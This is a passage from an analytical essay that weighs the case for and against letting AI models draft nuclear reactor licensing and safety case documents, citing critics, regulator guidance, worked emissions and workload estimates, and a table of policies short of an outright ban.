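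### Can a small error cause a disaster?

Guerra and Khlaaf write that "the most minute mistakes" in licensing can have catastrophic and cascading consequences. They give no example of an accident caused by an error in a licensing document, and the AI Now Institute cites only their report when it makes the same claim. They describe the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where minor equipment failures grew into a partial meltdown because the operators had too little information and training. The accident shows how small failures can combine in a plant, but those failures were not drafting errors.

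The Boeing 737 MAX is a closer case because key certification staff worked from outdated information. But Boeing had failed to tell them about a major design change, which is much more serious than a minute mistake.

A wrong operating limit could be dangerous, but nuclear designers put several barriers between the radioactive material and the public (defence in depth) so that a single failure should not cause a release. Most errors in a long submission would never affect the plant. This is a reason to check the statements that matter most to safety more thoroughly than the rest, but it is not by itself a reason to ban AI from drafting any of the submission.

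### Does writing build understanding?

In Guerra and Khlaaf's view, the purpose of producing documents is that "those responsible for the risks should understand and control them". They cite a British principle that operators must demonstrate effective understanding and control of a site's hazards. Britain's nuclear regulator has been revising its principles and expected to publish the final version in December 2026, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*. An engineer who has to explain why a cooling system will work may discover an assumption that nobody has tested. If a model writes the explanation, the company can end up with a correct document that none of its staff could have written.

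Guerra and Khlaaf cite a Microsoft presentation on nuclear licensing in which a user asks an OpenAI model to describe an image from a plant's license renewal application. They point out that nobody who needed that help would be qualified to work on the application. The demonstration makes licensing look like a matter of format and language, though a sales demonstration may use an easy question on purpose.

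Graydon and Lehman make a similar point about safety arguments in general. They say that thinking is the hard part and can't be automated, so a company may save only some typing. Supervising a model is also a different task from writing, and they found no study of how well people supervise one.

*People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025) offers a useful way to decide what to automate. It distinguishes the work in preparing a safety case that produces understanding from the work of handling large, awkward documents. The Farley request, a long document supporting a very short change to the plant's operating rules, involved a lot of document handling. Deciding whether the containment would withstand a broken steam line at the higher power is work that produces understanding.

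Bloomfield also tested whether AI can help with the thinking by asking ChatGPT and Gemini why the argument in an engineering project's report might fail. The exercise suggested interesting details and prompted clearer questions. But the models missed the objection that Bloomfield considered most important, finding only its general type. Bloomfield warns that using them can displace actual thinking and is "somewhat addictive". This is one expert's experience, but it suggests that these tools can help or harm understanding, depending on whether people think before or after they read the answer.

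People can also write a safety case without gaining much understanding. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its contractors had finished a safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, published in 2009, found that the safety case had missed serious dangers and had become a paperwork exercise because people widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. The accident supports Guerra and Khlaaf's view of what a safety case is for, but it also shows that human authorship doesn't guarantee the result they want. A tool that produces the paperwork with almost no effort could make this kind of failure more common.

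Many operators already pay consultants to write parts of their safety cases. *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, accepts work by others if the operator has the technical ability to understand and act on it. If operators could understand a safety case only by writing it themselves, regulators would have to ban drafting by consultants as well as by AI.

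The argument that writing a safety document helps engineers understand the system is the most durable of the three, but nobody appears to have measured the effect. An experiment could have one group of engineers write a section and another review an AI draft of it. Both groups would then answer questions about an unexpected fault without seeing the document. If the writers did much better, the case for limiting AI drafting would be far stronger.

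### The case for AI drafting

Supporters of AI drafting see much of the current work as a waste of expert time. The Department of Energy says that licensing involves repeated manual reviews and minor clerical changes that can take years. It proposes that "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". Idaho National Laboratory makes a similar case for its work with Microsoft. According to the American Nuclear Society's *INL to use Microsoft’s AI to streamline nuclear licensing*, reactor developers find licensing reports slow and expensive to compile.

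Khlaaf doubts that experts will keep this role. In 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*, she said that a set of the department's slides showed a more ambitious and dangerous plan, "including the elimination of human intervention". The slides covered other nuclear uses of AI as well as licensing, so they don't show that the department intends to file drafts that nobody has read.

Supporters also argue that drafting tools expose problems. A department spokesperson told Nuclear News that Gordian can find missing or inconsistent information that might otherwise go unnoticed through several rounds of human review. This is plausible, and the 201 gap markers in the AGN-201M draft illustrate how useful it could be. But a tool could compare the source documents and list the gaps and conflicts without writing the chapter, leaving that to an engineer.

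Delay is the other main argument. An Idaho laboratory report from 2023, quoted in Hogan Lovells' *Idaho National Laboratory recommendations on ways to improve NRC reactor licensing*, calls licensing one of the most time- and resource-intensive activities for developers of new reactors. Delay can also harm the public. Suppose a 300-megawatt reactor would run 90 per cent of the time and replace gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Each 30-day delay then means about 78,000 tonnes of extra emissions:

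300 × 24 × 30 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 77,760 tonnes

Guerra and Khlaaf would object that some new reactors are meant to power AI data centres instead of replacing gas on the public grid, in which case this benefit shrinks or disappears.

The calculation also applies only if writing is what delays the reactor. The department's estimate of four to six weeks per chapter comes to 72 to 108 weeks for an 18-chapter report, but several teams can write at once, and some chapters have to wait for engineering analyses. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, the NRC cut its planned review of TerraPower's Wyoming reactor from 27 months to 19, largely by carrying out management and expert reviews at the same time, which didn't depend on who wrote the application. The Alliance also attributes the longest reviews of the 2010s, which took six to nine years, mainly to applicants' own business decisions. AI drafting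 would probably save a developer money, but how much sooner a reactor would open is much less certain.

### Does the saved time go to review?

The case for AI drafting depends heavily on what experts do with the hours it saves them. The Department of Energy wants them to spend that time on review, but it has not published the number of hours spent reviewing Gordian's chapter.

The one figure from a reactor developer suggests the opposite. According to Energy Central, Aalo Atomics reduced its permitting workload by 92 per cent with generative AI and hopes to turn the reduction into savings of $80 million a year. Energy Central does not say whether that workload includes review. If it does, people now work only 8 hours for every 100 they worked before. A company that used to spend 20 of those 100 hours on review would have cut its review by more than half, even if all 8 remaining hours went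 to review. If the figure covers only writing and assembly, review could have stayed the same or grown.

Regulators also face deadlines that encourage the same choice. According to the NRC, the 2025 executive order treats its 12- and 18-month limits as maximums and directs the agency to adopt shorter ones where appropriate.

This doesn't prove that review has become worse, since a company can cut clerical work and keep every technical check. But there is no published evidence that the saved hours go to closer review, and the incentives favour lower costs and earlier filing. The department plans a further pilot of Gordian with approved safety documents, which would be a good opportunity to record the hours spent on writing, source checking and correction. Such records are needed to show whether experts validate the drafts as intended.

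### Policies short of a ban

A ban would prevent AI errors but not human ones. It would also be hard to enforce, because nobody can reliably tell whether a model wrote a finished page, and people who used one anyway would have a reason to hide it. The AI Now Institute's wording appears to also cover the NRC's own AI assistants and AI checks of human writing. Less drastic policies would keep some of the benefits.

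| Policy | What it would prevent | Main cost | Objection that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only for formatting and consistency checks | Reports of work nobody did, and other invented text | Most of the drafting time saved | Staff may trust a clean result too much |
| AI drafts only low-consequence sections | AI errors in hazard and accident analyses | Part of the time saved, plus the work of sorting sections | A harmless-looking section can contain an important value |
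| AI drafts everything, and people check each statement against its source | Most unsupported statements and copying errors | Many hours of expert checking | Omissions, faulty sources and loss of understanding |

The checks-only policy fits the evidence for gap-finding well. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance suggests a similar approach for the NRC, with AI tools that flag issues early and identify changes that need another look. But "formatting" can change what a sentence means. Bloomfield had Gemini Pro convert 285 real safety claims into simple logical statements and then back into English. The model altered or lost the meaning of 36, about 13 per cent. In one, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities". This was a harder task than fixing headings, but it shows why a checking tool should suggest changes for a person to accept and never rewrite approved text by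 itself.

Nuclear regulators already give more attention to riskier subjects, and limiting AI by consequence applies the same idea. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultant's report for the British regulator, treats tolerance of AI failure and human supervision as factors in whether to adopt an AI system. It names generating safety cases as a possible use. If AI were limited by consequence, a model might draft the description of the site's roads, while engineers would write the accident analysis and the reasons for each operating limit. The engineers would therefore still do most of the thinking that builds understanding.

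Low-consequence sections are hard to identify because a routine description can contain a value like the Idaho containment's leakage limit. A company should therefore grade values as well as sections by consequence. Any number used in a safety calculation would need a full source check, even in a section that AI is allowed to draft.

A company might give up fairly little by keeping AI out of the sections where errors matter most. As an invented example, suppose a safety analysis report takes 10,000 hours of expert work, including 4,000 on low-consequence sections, and AI halves the work on any section it drafts. Using AI only for the low-consequence sections saves 2,000 hours, while using it for the whole report saves 5,000. If the important sections then need an extra 2,000 hours of checking, using AI for the whole report saves 3,000 hours, only 1,000 more than using it for the low-consequence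 sections alone.

Guerra and Khlaaf's security warnings apply to all these policies. They warn that attackers could tamper with models or obtain sensitive plant data, and that wider access to nuclear information could help spread nuclear weapons. Running a model on the operator's own computers exposes less data, but someone could still have tampered with the model before delivery.

Under the guide from Britain's regulator, the ONR, operators can use AI in a safety case, including to draft text, but they should be open about where and how they used it and apply appropriate oversight. The guide is advice to inspectors, not law, but it covers drafting more directly than anything the US regulators have published. It also lets inspectors test whether the operator understands the safety case. If a company files a full AI draft, the inspector could ask its engineers to explain, without the document,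 which assumptions the safety argument depends on and what would happen if one were wrong.
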